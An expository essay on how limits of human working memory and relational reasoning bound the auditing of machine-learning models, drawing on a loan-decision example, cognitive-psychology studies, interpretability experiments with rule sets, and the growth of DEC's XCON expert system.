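# How far human cognitive limits bound the auditing of learned model behaviour

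## What an audit asks of people, and how much people can hold in mind

An audit of a machine-learning model tests whether the model has a given fault or property, such as a bias against one group of people, a hidden aim, or a reliance on the wrong cue. Most audits at some point involve a person trying to understand why the model gave a particular output, and that person can keep only a few items in mind at once. A large neural network, whose behaviour comes from a great many numerical weights adjusted during training, may use millions of internal patterns, most of which nobody has named. How far this mismatch limits auditing depends on what people must do in an audit and on what psychologists have found people unable to do.

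Take a loan. A woman asks her bank for £12,000. She has missed one payment in the past two years, repayments on her other debts take 38% of her income, and her oldest account is six years old. Suppose the bank decides with a model of five rules:

1. Decline anyone who has missed three or more payments in the past two years.
2. Decline anyone whose repayments take more than 45% of income.
3. Decline anyone who asks for more than £5,000 and whose oldest account is under a year old.
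4. Decline anyone who has missed at least one payment and whose repayments take more than 35% of income.
5. Approve everyone else.

Rule 4 applies to her. Anyone who can read can confirm this in under a minute, and can also tell her that a clean payment record, or repayments at 35% of income or less, would have changed the answer.

Now suppose the bank uses a neural network. Her details go in as numbers, along with several hundred others from her transaction history. The network multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through more layers that do the same. It outputs 0.31, which is below the bank's cut-off, so she again gets no loan. The bank could print out every multiplication for her, but hardly any would mean anything to a loan officer.

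The auditor can already see how the rules produced the refusal, so the auditor wants to know whether they are good rules: whether the 35% threshold disadvantages some groups more than others, whether a missed payment predicts default equally well for people with irregular wages, and how many applicants rule 4 excludes. The same questions apply to the network, but the auditor cannot begin to answer them because nobody yet knows what the network responded to. It may have been the missed payment, or a pattern of spending that correlates with the applicant's neighbourhood and, through that, her ethnicity.

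Being able to read a model is not enough to audit it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), an early attempt to sort out what people mean when they call a model interpretable, gives a real example from credit scoring. The American company FICO trains its scores with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. One input is the debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same amount, even though they are no more able to repay. Anyone can read the weights, but it takes knowledge of borrowers to see that they can game this input.

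The five-rule model is a small example of a rule set, a model made of if-then rules over named inputs. The neural network has learned features instead of named internal parts. At each layer, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. A learned feature is an unnamed pattern that training produced in that activity, usually a direction in the space. Researchers now extract such features in bulk with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, but the extracted features still have no names.

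An explanation is any account, in words, pictures or numbers, of why a model gave an output or how it works in general. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. Suppose the bank writes to the woman that it declined her because of a missed payment. She did miss one, and the letter sounds reasonable, but it is unfaithful if the network would have declined her even if she had paid on time. Lipton points out that the reasons people give for their own decisions have the same weakness. They may be useful, but they are unlikely to reveal how the brain reached the decision. He also asks how anyone could prove that an explanation given under the European Union's then-proposed right to explanation was "correct and not merely appeasing".

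Lipton's most lasting contribution is probably the term simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its input by following its steps. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts the term, ties it to the mental effort of tracing a path through a model, and limits the depth of its decision trees for that reason. Lipton describes two versions of the idea. The strict version requires that a person can contemplate the entire model at once, while the looser one requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation "in *reasonable* time".

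A model can be very large and still take little work to run. A decision tree is a chart of questions in which each answer leads to the next question and finally to a verdict. A tree ten yes/no questions deep can have 1,024 end points, yet any one applicant meets only ten questions. Following her path is easy, but nobody contemplates the whole tree at once. Lipton notes this difference between size and work, and concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, since a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, though he thinks human limits confine the dispute to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a factor of a thousand is the difference between a minute's reading and two working days.

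### Four ways an auditor can fail

It is easy to say that a network is too complex for people to understand and to mean any of four things by it.

The capacity limit is how many items, or how many interacting variables, a person can handle at once. An auditor runs into it when a refusal depends on five facts about the applicant that matter only in combination.

The time limit is how much material people can read and judge in the hours available for an audit. An auditor checking 5,000 rules, each as simple as rule 4, would only have to think about one at a time, but at thirty seconds each, the rules would still take about 42 hours.

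A vocabulary gap exists when a model uses a distinction for which people have no word or concept. For example, the network might respond to a pattern in the timing of card payments that no banker has noticed. An auditor can easily hold this single pattern in mind, but may still not understand it after another month of study. Lipton comes close to describing this limit with decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fails this requirement however small it is.

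Finally, coverage is the share of a model's behaviour or internals that an audit examines. An auditor might understand this one refusal completely and know nothing about the other 200,000 decisions the bank made that year.

Distinguishing these limits is useful in practice because they have different remedies. A shorter explanation reduces the load on capacity, and more staff provide more hours and better coverage, but neither supplies a missing concept. The psychologist Graeme Halford described a pure capacity limit in remarks about his research on overloaded operators and decision makers (University of Queensland, 1998). He said such people typically have all the knowledge and skill the task needs, but have trouble with the amount they must integrate in a single decision. An auditor facing an unnamed learned feature can have the opposite problem, with enough capacity to consider the feature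 but no concept for it.

### From seven items to four

Working memory is the small store in which a person keeps and combines items while thinking. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven chunks, plus or minus two. Cowan (2001) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that Miller had offered this number as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the true limit is smaller. From a wide survey of experiments, Cowan put the population average at three to five chunks and the range across individuals at two to six.

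A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one unit. Cowan defines it as a group of concepts with strong links to one another and much weaker links to whatever else the person is thinking about. For example, someone who spots the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS in the string "fbicbsibmirs" can treat its twelve letters as four chunks. Cowan cautions that even these chunks may not be fully separate, since the FBI and the IRS are both government agencies and one may help a person remember the other.

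How, then, did seven come to look right? On Cowan's account people in ordinary memory tests get help from outside the limited store. A person might recall eight items by silently reciting five of them while holding the other three in attention. The score of eight is real enough, but Cowan would call it a compound estimate, a mixture of the central limit and other aids. To see the limit by itself an experimenter has to remove the aids or find a way round them, and he lists four situations in which this works:

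- So much arrives at once that people have no chance to regroup it, as when a large array of items appears all together.
- The experimenter blocks regrouping and silent recitation by other means, for instance by having people repeat one word over and over.
- Performance changes abruptly at a certain number, as when people count a few objects quickly and accurately but slow down or err beyond about four.
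- The limit leaves indirect traces, such as the tendency of people who recall long lists to produce the items in clusters of about four.

He also excludes tests in which the display stays in view while people answer, because they can empty the store and refill it, so the score is a poor measure of the store's size. He excludes nonsense words because a person may store each one as several separate syllables, making capacity look smaller than it is.

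The strength of this case is that quite different procedures give similar numbers. Its weakness is that most of the studies did not check directly whether people were chunking. Cowan infers the size of the chunks from the demands of each task and treats the agreement among the results as support for the inference, which a sceptic may find a little circular. Cowan himself sets out seven rival positions, including that items fade with time rather than overflow a limited store, that there are only scheduling conflicts and no capacity limit, and that every task has its own limit.

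Psychologists still disagree about whether working memory holds four units or seven. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare Cowan's four-unit model with a seven-unit model from another tradition. In the first group of experiments, the average capacity estimate was the same whether people saw the material briefly or for longer, which is evidence that viewing time did not cause the discrepancy in that task. The paper's full title suggests that the answer may depend partly on what one counts as a unit. The difference between four and seven matters less to someone auditing a model with thousands of parts than it does to psychologists.

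### Variables that only make sense together

An auditor has to see how several things relate to one another, which is harder than reciting a list and more often needed. A separate line of experiments measures this ability. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions.

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In a two-way interaction, for example, a missed payment hurts a loan applicant's chances more if her debts are high. In a three-way interaction, the extra harm from high debts is greater for new customers than for old ones. In a four-way interaction, this gap between new and old customers is wider for large loans than for small ones. In a five-way interaction, the amount by which the gap widens differs between renters and homeowners. Most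 readers lose track somewhere in this sequence, and the experiment suggests that this is normal.

The participants were 30 academics who had experience with data of this kind. Each saw a set of bar graphs, based on made-up data, with an incomplete verbal description, and was timed completing the description to match the graphs. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news account of the work, explains that the experimenters chose unfamiliar problems to keep people from combining steps, as a baker does when treating creaming the butter, sugar and egg as one step. They also matched the crucial problems for the number of bars and the amount of text by comparing two smaller interactions with one larger interaction. Problems with more variables therefore did not take more reading, which makes the study better evidence about capacity than about time.

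Accuracy and speed both dropped significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, the academics did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, and people made remarks such as "I kept losing information". Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure defined on four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

Why should five variables be so much worse than three? A little arithmetic helps. Write p(1,1) for the approval rate among applicants with a missed payment and high debts, p(0,1) for those with no missed payment and high debts, and so on. The two-way interaction is

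[p(1,1) − p(0,1)] − [p(1,0) − p(0,0)],

a difference between two differences, and it needs all four numbers. A three-way interaction is the difference between two expressions of this form and needs eight numbers. An interaction among n yes/no variables needs 2ⁿ of them. Leave one out and the quantity no longer exists, so a person cannot settle part of the problem, put it aside and come back for the rest without carrying something over. In a release from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford described the four-way problems as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars".

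The graphs accompanied the sentences, so the participants did not have to memorise the data, but they still lost track of the structure. A better display may therefore not solve the problem of complex models.

The study is limited because it tested 30 people on one kind of task, using sentences that are awkward to parse at any order of interaction. Still, its result is harder to dismiss because few auditors will have more practice than its participants at reading such graphs. In the same release, Halford said that if the world had five dimensions, people would be unable to understand it. That claim goes well beyond the data, and mathematicians already use algebra to work in five dimensions and in five hundred.

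He also said that a worker who faces too many variables may freeze, or may simplify the task by leaving some of them out and so reach the wrong decision. An auditor who simplified in this way would approve a simpler model than the one the bank is running. The auditor might notice, since people's confidence in the experiment fell as the problems grew, which suggests that they had some sense of being overloaded. But Halford said in 1998 that overload too often comes to light only after the event. The confidence ratings are data and the remark about workplaces is an expert's opinion, but the experiment showed people every variable, which a real model may not do.

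The limits on holding items in mind and on relating them to each other may be closely connected. In 2001, Cowan listed Halford's earlier work among the rival views because it posited separate capacities for storage and processing. The two later co-wrote *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007), which proposed that working memory and reasoning share related limits, which researchers count in items for memory and in relationships between elements for reasoning.

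A later finding would fit with that. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember lists of words and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more errors when the lists were longer. They mostly confused the right word with another word on the same list, and very rarely with a word that was not on it. They had remembered the words but lost track of where each one belonged. If the same pattern held for the loan rules, someone keeping them in mind would remember the figures 35% and 45% but attach them to the wrong rules.

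### When effects add and when they do not

The same arithmetic applies to what an auditor has to read. Suppose a yes/no outcome depends on n yes/no inputs. If all the inputs interact, with no shortcut, the only complete description is a table with one row for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. If the effects instead add, each "yes" contributes a fixed number of points, positive or negative, and the outcome is "yes" when the total passes a cut-off. The auditor can then check separately whether each input's points are sensible, which takes n judgements.

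| Yes/no inputs | Judgements if effects add | Rows if all interact | Reading time at ten seconds a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 80 seconds |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | about 5 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | just under 3 hours |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2,900 hours |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 3 million hours |

With five inputs, the table fits on a page and takes a few minutes to read, but five interacting variables are already more than the academics in Halford's study could handle. Mental capacity is therefore a limit even when there is enough time to read the table. With twenty inputs, the table also takes too long to read.

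Even additive models can be hard to audit. A missed payment changes every applicant's score by the same number of points, but whether it puts an applicant below the cut-off depends on the rest of her total, and a person needs paper to add up twenty numbers reliably. Lipton raises a subtler difficulty with linear models in general, which is that the weight on one input can change depending on which other inputs the model includes. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. An auditor who judges weights one at a time therefore still needs to know what else is in the model.

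The interacting case is often easier to audit than one would expect from 2ⁿ. The five loan rules sort applicants by three bands of missed payments, three bands of debt, old or new accounts, and large or small loans. That makes 36 kinds of applicant, of whom nine get a loan. Five lines cover all 36 because each rule joins at most two conditions and any one rule is enough to refuse a loan. The reader can check one rule and forget it before going on to the next.

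A different shortcut works for a model that outputs "yes" whenever an odd number of its inputs are "yes". Every input matters in every row of the table, and no system of points reproduces the model's output. But anyone who knows what an odd number is can state the rule in one short sentence and apply it to twenty inputs by counting, while a person without that concept would have to work from a table of about a million rows. How difficult a model is for people therefore depends partly on which concepts they already have, which a count of variables doesn't measure.

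### Chunks, expertise and paper

Expertise works in much the same way. Cowan cites research on chess in which the best players had larger chunks than the others, not more of them. He sees no limit on the size of a chunk that rests on long-term knowledge, but a chunk that someone assembles on the spot can hold only about four parts, because all of them must be in attention together while the new links form. A loan officer with twenty years' experience might see "seasonal worker, sound record, bad winter" as one familiar type of applicant, where a trainee sees half a dozen facts.

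A person has no comparable help with a learned feature that has no name, because long-term memory holds nothing to attach it to. The closest equivalent in memory experiments may be the nonsense word, which breaks into fragments and so takes up more room in memory than a familiar word. If the comparison is sound, lacking a word for a feature would both hide its meaning and make it harder to think about. This is conjecture, since Cowan writes about human memory and makes no claim about neural networks.

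Chunking also has a drawback, and theorists' disagreement about what limits working memory helps clarify it. According to the slots theory, working memory has a fixed number of places, roughly four. People remember an item precisely if it gets a place and have to guess if it doesn't. According to the resource theory, there is no fixed number of places, and all items share a common resource, so each added item makes people's memory of all of them less precise.

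In a standard test, people see several coloured bars at different angles, then see a grey bar at one of those angles and pick its original colour on a colour wheel. If memory consists of slots, their answers should be a mixture of near-perfect matches and random guesses, whereas if it is a shared resource, their answers should scatter more widely as the number of bars grows. Some experiments support each account.

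Soni and Frank (2025) offer a hybrid model in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia circuit*. They simulated a network based on brain regions that store information and control what enters the store. The network had separate, slot-like places for items, but it could also merge two similar colours into one place, losing some precision. It learned from reward alone when to merge, and it relied more on merging as the number of items rose. Soni and Frank report that people also adjust their chunking in response to feedback.

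Surprisingly, on a task with four items, a network with two storage places and the ability to merge gave more exact answers than a network with eight places and no merging, though the smaller network also guessed slightly more often. The larger network managed its space poorly. It read from about two and a half places at once on average, while networks with two places read from about one, so it mixed wrong answers into right ones. It was also hard for the larger network to learn from reward which of its many storage and retrieval steps had been the right one.

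Soni and Frank take this as a hint that the human limit is computational rather than anatomical, since a brain with more places might not learn to use them. The comparison leaves out trials on which a network gave no answer, and the two-place network had twice as many of those, roughly 24% against 12%. The result also comes from a simulation, so it suggests why a small store might be a good design but does not measure anyone's memory.

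The loss of precision matters most for auditing. Soni and Frank give the example of a shopper who remembers "dairy" instead of milk and cheese. An auditor might likewise combine the debt ratio, the number of credit lines and the missed payments into "financial strain", which leaves room to think about strain, income and region together. But this grouping would hide a fault in how the network treats credit lines in particular.

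Paper and screens also help, because they hold items so that the person does not have to. Cowan mentions an experiment in which people beat the usual limit just by learning to store digits on their fingers. He excludes displays that stay in view because people can look again and refresh their memory as often as they like, which is also true in nearly every real audit. A good screen may also help by leaving things out. Soni and Frank note that differences between people in measured capacity come largely from how well they filter out distractions, so a crowded dashboard could well make auditing harder.

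These experiments therefore leave open how far the same limits constrain auditing. Cowan and Halford measured the limits of unaided thought at one moment, whereas an audit may have a team, several weeks, written notes, statistics and software that runs the model on any input the auditors choose. If a model's behaviour can be split into parts that a person can check one at a time and write down, a limit of four chunks at a time will slow the audit but need not prevent the auditors from understanding the behaviour.

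When the structure does not split into smaller parts, written notes help with part of the problem. An auditor can correctly calculate a four-way interaction on paper, using fifteen subtractions, and still be unable to say what the result means for an applicant. Some audit questions need only the number. For example, an auditor can find out whether the network refuses women more often than men with the same finances by running the cases and counting the refusals. Explaining why it does so may require holding the whole structure in mind, and the limit of about four variables still applies unless somebody finds a way to divide the structure or a concept that covers it.

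## Following a small set of rules by hand

Rule sets are about the easiest models to audit, so if the limits of working memory cause trouble with them, they will cause more with other models. Most of the experiments use rule sets slightly harder to follow than the bank's, in which some rules define a term that other rules use.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, give an example about what an alien likes to eat. In plain sentences, it comes to this:

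1. On a rainy weekend, the alien is sad.
2. Spinach or chocolate gives the alien gas, which it hates.
3. When the alien is sad, it wants either vegetables with candy, or spices.

Suppose it is a rainy weekend and the system recommends spinach and toffee. A person checking whether the rules support that meal might work like this:

| Step | What the person does | What they hold in mind | What they can look at again |
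|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scans for conditions that match the day, and finds that rule 1 applies | That both parts of rule 1 match | The facts about the day, the rules |
| 2 | Sees that "sad" is not a food, and looks for a rule that uses it | "Sad" | The rules |
| 3 | Reads the output of rule 3 | Two options: vegetables with candy, or spices | Rule 3 |
| 4 | Looks up the two foods, and finds a vegetable and a candy | How much of the first option the meal has met | The recommendation, a list of food types |
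| 5 | Checks the remaining rule, and finds that spinach rules the meal out | That the meal had passed until now | The recommendation, rule 2 |

Following the rules by hand requires keeping no more than two or three items in mind at once, and anyone who forgets one can look again. Mistakes are still easy to make. A person who stops after the fourth step will wrongly approve the meal because they did not read every rule, regardless of how much they can remember.

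### Six experiments about aliens

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people following sets of rules by hand. They ran six experiments and recruited 150 people for each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Three experiments were about aliens' food and three about their medicine, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rule sets themselves, in the form a learning algorithm would produce. The rules, the observations about the alien and a dictionary of terms stayed on the screen.

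One experiment in each subject varied the size of the rule set: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. Another varied the number of intermediate concepts, such as "sad" in the example above, between 1, 3 and 5, and also whether those concepts had names. The remaining one varied how often the relevant observations turned up in the rules. Each person took part in one experiment and answered three kinds of question:

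- In simulation, they worked out what the system would recommend.
- In verification, they said whether a given recommendation fitted the rules.
- In the counterfactual task, they said whether a recommendation would change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, if one observation were different.

The simulation task directly tests Lipton's simulatability. The counterfactual task is closer to the questions a fairness auditor asks, such as whether the bank would have lent to the same applicant if she had been a man.

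The instructions put accuracy first and speed second. Lage and colleagues estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added, using only the times of people who answered correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds slower | 1.0 seconds slower |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 seconds slower | 1.6 seconds slower |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds slower | 5.9 seconds slower |
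| One more repetition of the relevant observations | 1.9 seconds slower (not significant) | 0.9 seconds slower (not significant) |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | 13.0 seconds faster | 7.9 seconds faster |

At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds eight or nine seconds, and going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds. An extra line adds little time because a reader can skip it on seeing that its conditions do not match. The experimenters chose to lengthen outputs and not conditions because people had to read an output clause to the end. A new concept adds still more time, probably because the reader has to work out whether it holds before using it.

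None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think their instructions led people to answer more slowly instead of making more errors, and their pilot studies support this explanation. When they hurried people or set a time limit, accuracy was much lower, because people preferred guessing to leaving a question unanswered. An auditor who has to clear a quota of cases by a deadline is under similar time pressure.

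The kind of question affected accuracy. In the experiments on size, the regression weights imply that the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question in medicine, and under a fifth in food. Counterfactual questions also took 21 seconds longer in medicine and 14 seconds longer in food. People probably applied the rules to the original case and then to the altered one, so they had to remember the first verdict while working out the second. In the medical experiment on concepts, however, verification questions took longer than counterfactual ones.

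Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines had a significant effect on response time only for food, but their table of results shows a significant effect only for medicine. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer report on the same experiments, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) give p-values of about 0.00001 for medicine and 0.003 for food, and the food result is not significant after their correction for multiple tests. The text of the shorter paper reverses the two subjects in several other places, so somebody may have swapped the labels. The discrepancy matters little because the two estimates are close, at 1.2 and 1.0 seconds.

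The selection of participants matters more. Lage and colleagues dropped anyone who failed both sets of practice questions, and six others who spent more than five minutes on one question. That left between 52 and 70 people in each experiment, or 367 of the original 900. Some of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but others may have found the logic too hard. The results therefore describe people who could already follow rules of this kind. This selection may suit a study of professional auditors, but the results are little help in judging whether a bank's customers could follow the rules used to refuse them.

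The earlier study by Narayanan and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with the 2019 one, also found that more lines and more concepts made people slower. They recruited 600 people, kept between 70 and 88 in each of six experiments, and tested only verification, with rule sets of 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds for food and 3.3 for medicine, about three times as much as in 2019. The time per line evidently depends on the task and the design of the rule set, so it would be unwise to extrapolate either figure to a model with thousands of rules.

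In the earlier study's medical experiments, accuracy fell slightly as the rule sets got longer and, oddly, rose slightly as they introduced more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty may make people think more slowly and carefully, but leave the question to later work. The 2019 experiments found neither effect on accuracy.

### Why names made people slower

Both groups of experimenters expected that naming a set of conditions would help. In one of the 2018 rule sets, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy", and later rules mention only "windy". The alternative is to repeat "checking the news or coughing" wherever it is needed. On a simple account of chunking, the name should make the rules easier to follow because one word replaces several conditions.

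People were faster without the names, by 13 and 8 seconds in 2019 and by 15 and 12 seconds in 2018. This may be partly because each name needs an extra line to define it. With three concepts on average, the extra lines would account for most of the delay at the time added per line in 2018, but for well under half of it at the time added per line in 2019. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may also make a rule set harder to scan, or that people may prefer to work out the answer from one long line instead of two short ones.

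The result counts against the idea that any label creates a chunk. It counts less strongly against Cowan's account, which requires strong links among a chunk's items. Readers had learned the odd new meaning of "windy" only seconds earlier, and in the 2019 experiments each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so readers had little chance to save as much effort as learning it took. Lage and colleagues call for tests with familiar concepts and with concepts that are used more often. They also cite an earlier study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

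Narayanan and colleagues compare naming a concept in a rule set to naming a node in a neural network. If the comparison holds, naming a learned feature could at first slow an auditor down, because the auditor has to look up what the name means each time.

### When the page does not hold everything

More recent experiments change the task so that memory limits matter again. In *Choosing Complexity*, Gill and Qiao (2026) had students type a letter, see a random letter from the computer, and type again, twenty times in sixty seconds. The screen showed a rule for what to type. The easiest rule was to type x until an "a" appeared and then y for the rest of the round. The hardest was to type x until they had seen an "a", later a "b" and later another "b", then switch to y and start over at the next "a".

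In pilot sessions where students attempted every rule, 98.1% of attempts at the easiest rule were free of errors, against 43.2% at the hardest. The hardest rule is one or two sentences long and stayed on the screen throughout. Students only had to remember which of four stages they had reached, but the stage could change with every letter and was not shown. A single mistake made the whole round count as an error, and someone who gets each letter right 96% of the time will get twenty in a row right only about 44% of the time.

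Gill and Qiao added the time limit to produce more mistakes, and they counted running out of time as a failure. Their figures therefore mix the difficulty of keeping track with the difficulty of doing it quickly.

In the main experiment, 307 students chose between an easier rule and a harder, better-paid one. Gill and Qiao estimate that about three-quarters of the choices were the more profitable ones, and that in the rest the students chose rules that were too hard. Auditors may similarly overestimate their ability to follow rules.

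Rules are harder again to use when they leave the page altogether. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether rules that a program had learned could teach people to play a game. They proposed that such rules help only within a "cognitive window", which has two conditions:

- The rules must be simple enough to learn. If they are too complex, people do worse than they would have done with no explanation.
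- Applying the rules must take less mental work than solving the problem without them. Otherwise the explanation brings no benefit.

For the condition on learning, Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching through possible rule sets. The number of possibilities is

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n),

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates a rule can follow, p the number of basic concepts and j the most conditions one rule can have. With the values they use for their game (m = 4, p = 2, j = 2), this comes to 32ⁿ. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. For the condition on mental work, they count the symbols a person would have to process at every step. A noughts-and-crosses board, for example, costs ten: one for each square and one for the board. They compare the total with that for a solution that uses only the legal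 moves and the definition of a win.

The researchers first tried noughts and crosses on British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and Mechanical Turk workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the explanations seemed to overwhelm the children. They then switched to the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses, though most people will not notice. Players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three matching resources.

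Everyone practised on positions with the correct moves marked, and one group also saw the program's rules as text and pictures. The rule for winning in two moves, for instance, is to make a move that gives you two threats and leaves your opponent with none. Both groups then played new positions without seeing the rules.

Among 58 Mechanical Turk workers, those who had seen the rules did better than those who had not at positions they could win in two moves, no better at wins in one, and worse at wins in three. The cognitive window, in which a rule helps only if it saves work and is short enough to follow, accounts for all of these results. The rule for winning in one saves no work, since a player can look for the winning move, and the rule for winning in three has seven clauses when written out in full. Ai and colleagues used what participants could write down about their strategies to put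 the limit at two clauses for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for a group of students. An earlier chess-learning program had allowed seven clauses, give or take two, based on Miller's estimate.

These results only weakly support a general law. The limits of two and four came from the same experiment they were supposed to explain. The student comparison had nine people, only two of whom had learned without the rules, and its results were not significant. The 58 workers were selected from 90 for their middling scores before training. Still, the result for wins in three is a useful warning, because reading the rules made people play worse even though the rules were correct.

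*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) extended the window to the order in which people learn concepts. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) studied a different skill, choosing the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. They analysed results from 144 people in three groups, which received no explanations, short explanations by an expert, or longer explanations that language models wrote from learned rules. The explanations made no significant difference overall, either on circuits or on two related problems.

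Among the 56 people who had started well, the expert's short explanations helped on circuits, but the longer ones did not. Language models acting as judges had preferred the longer ones. Ai and colleagues looked for this pattern after the main test had failed, so it needs a new trial before anyone relies on it.

### When a longer explanation is better

Shorter is not always better, though. Lage and colleagues cite work by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand. They also describe a study by Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who varied whether explanations of a recommendation system were entirely true and whether they were complete. Completeness was important for people to form an accurate picture of how the system worked, but the study was qualitative and did not measure how much it helped.

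These findings need not conflict with those about response time, since following a model through one case is different from knowing how it behaves in general. If the bank cut rule 4 from its published list, everyone would get through the list faster, but the woman it refused would wrongly conclude that she should have got the loan. For an auditor, the missing rule would be a worse problem than the extra seconds needed to read it. Lage and colleagues say it is unclear whether the disagreement among studies comes from the models, the tasks, the subject matter or different ideas of what "interpretable" means.

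### Looking for a ceiling

In the 2019 experiments, people working with ten lines of rules were not significantly less accurate than people working with two, even though ten exceeds both estimates, four and seven, of how many items a person can hold in mind. Accuracy also did not fall significantly with five intermediate concepts, although the answer depended on all five. Three sizes of rule set are too few to detect a gradual decline in accuracy, but a collapse at four or seven lines would have been hard to miss.

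In the longer report by Lage and colleagues, every question involved exactly three observations about the alien, however many lines the rule set had, which helps explain the result. Longer rule sets gave people more to read but no more observations to combine, and Halford's academics could manage at least three variables. Intermediate concepts did add steps, but people could work them out one at a time with the definitions in front of them.

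These experiments mostly measured a time limit. Each extra line added about a second and each extra concept about six seconds in the 2019 study, while each extra line added rather more time in the 2018 study. The capacity limit matters more when people have to remember something the page does not show, such as their place in a sequence or a rule they read ten minutes ago. Neither study tested a rule set with more than ten lines, not counting the lines that define concepts, and a bank's real lending policy may have hundreds.

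## What happens when a rule-based system grows

Even a bank with hundreds of lending rules would have a small rule set by the standards of the 1980s, when the American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) relied on a program with several thousand. The people who worked on that program recorded what happened as it grew.

DEC let customers choose their computers' parts from a long list, so an order might lack a cable or include two components that did not work together. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which caused a bottleneck. To automate the checking, DEC and a group led by John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University began building an expert system in 1978, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a narrow task. The university called it R1 and DEC called it XCON. It worked out which parts an order lacked and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components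 of a typical machine fitted together.

DEC had already tried three times to automate the job. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), a review of several such projects, blames these failures partly on conventional programming, which made it hard to see how the pieces of a program interacted and hard to change them. XCON's builders instead wrote its knowledge as explicit if-then rules, for much the same reason that people now expect rule sets to be easy to audit.

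The version that DEC tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) give later counts.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980 | about 750 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| About a year later | about 1,000 | Polit |
| By 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| By 1986 | about 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
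| By 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The last jump may look more sudden than it was, since an article can print a count that is already out of date.

Bobrow and colleagues break down the first 2,500 or so additions. Just under 40% were major refinements to XCON's existing knowledge, and another 10% were minor ones. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the task to include work such as laying out cables. So about half of the growth came from DEC expanding the program's job, and better rule-writing would not have prevented it.

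The rules also kept changing. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, and Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the system's product knowledge changed annually. Half of 6,200 rules a year is about twelve every working day. At thirty seconds a rule, an auditor could read the whole set in 52 hours, but the findings would start to go out of date within a day.

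### Rules that are clear one at a time

Bobrow and colleagues give a typical XCON rule in near-English. If the program is putting modules into a box and has chosen which module to try, and certain other conditions hold, it should start checking the panel space for a part called a multiplexer. A reader can understand the rule and still not know when the program will apply it or what other rules will have done by then.

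XCON kept a record of the current state of each order. It found the rules whose conditions matched the record, picked one, and carried out its action. This usually changed the record, and so changed which rules matched next. Rules could therefore affect one another without mentioning one another, as in this made-up example:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller.
2. If a part has no free slot, add a second box.
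3. If there is a second box, replace the short cable with a long one.

Now the company starts selling extra memory, and someone adds a fourth rule that puts the memory in the first free slot. Some customers who order memory and a disk drive start receiving a second box and a long cable, although nobody has changed the rules about boxes or cables. If the memory could have gone somewhere else, these customers are paying for a box they do not need. All four rules look sensible, and a reader would find the mistake only by working through them in order. The bank's four refusal rules, by contrast, give the same answers in any order.

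A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. At ten seconds a pair, checking them all would take one person about thirty years. Most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. Interactions can also involve a chain of more than two rules, as in the example above.

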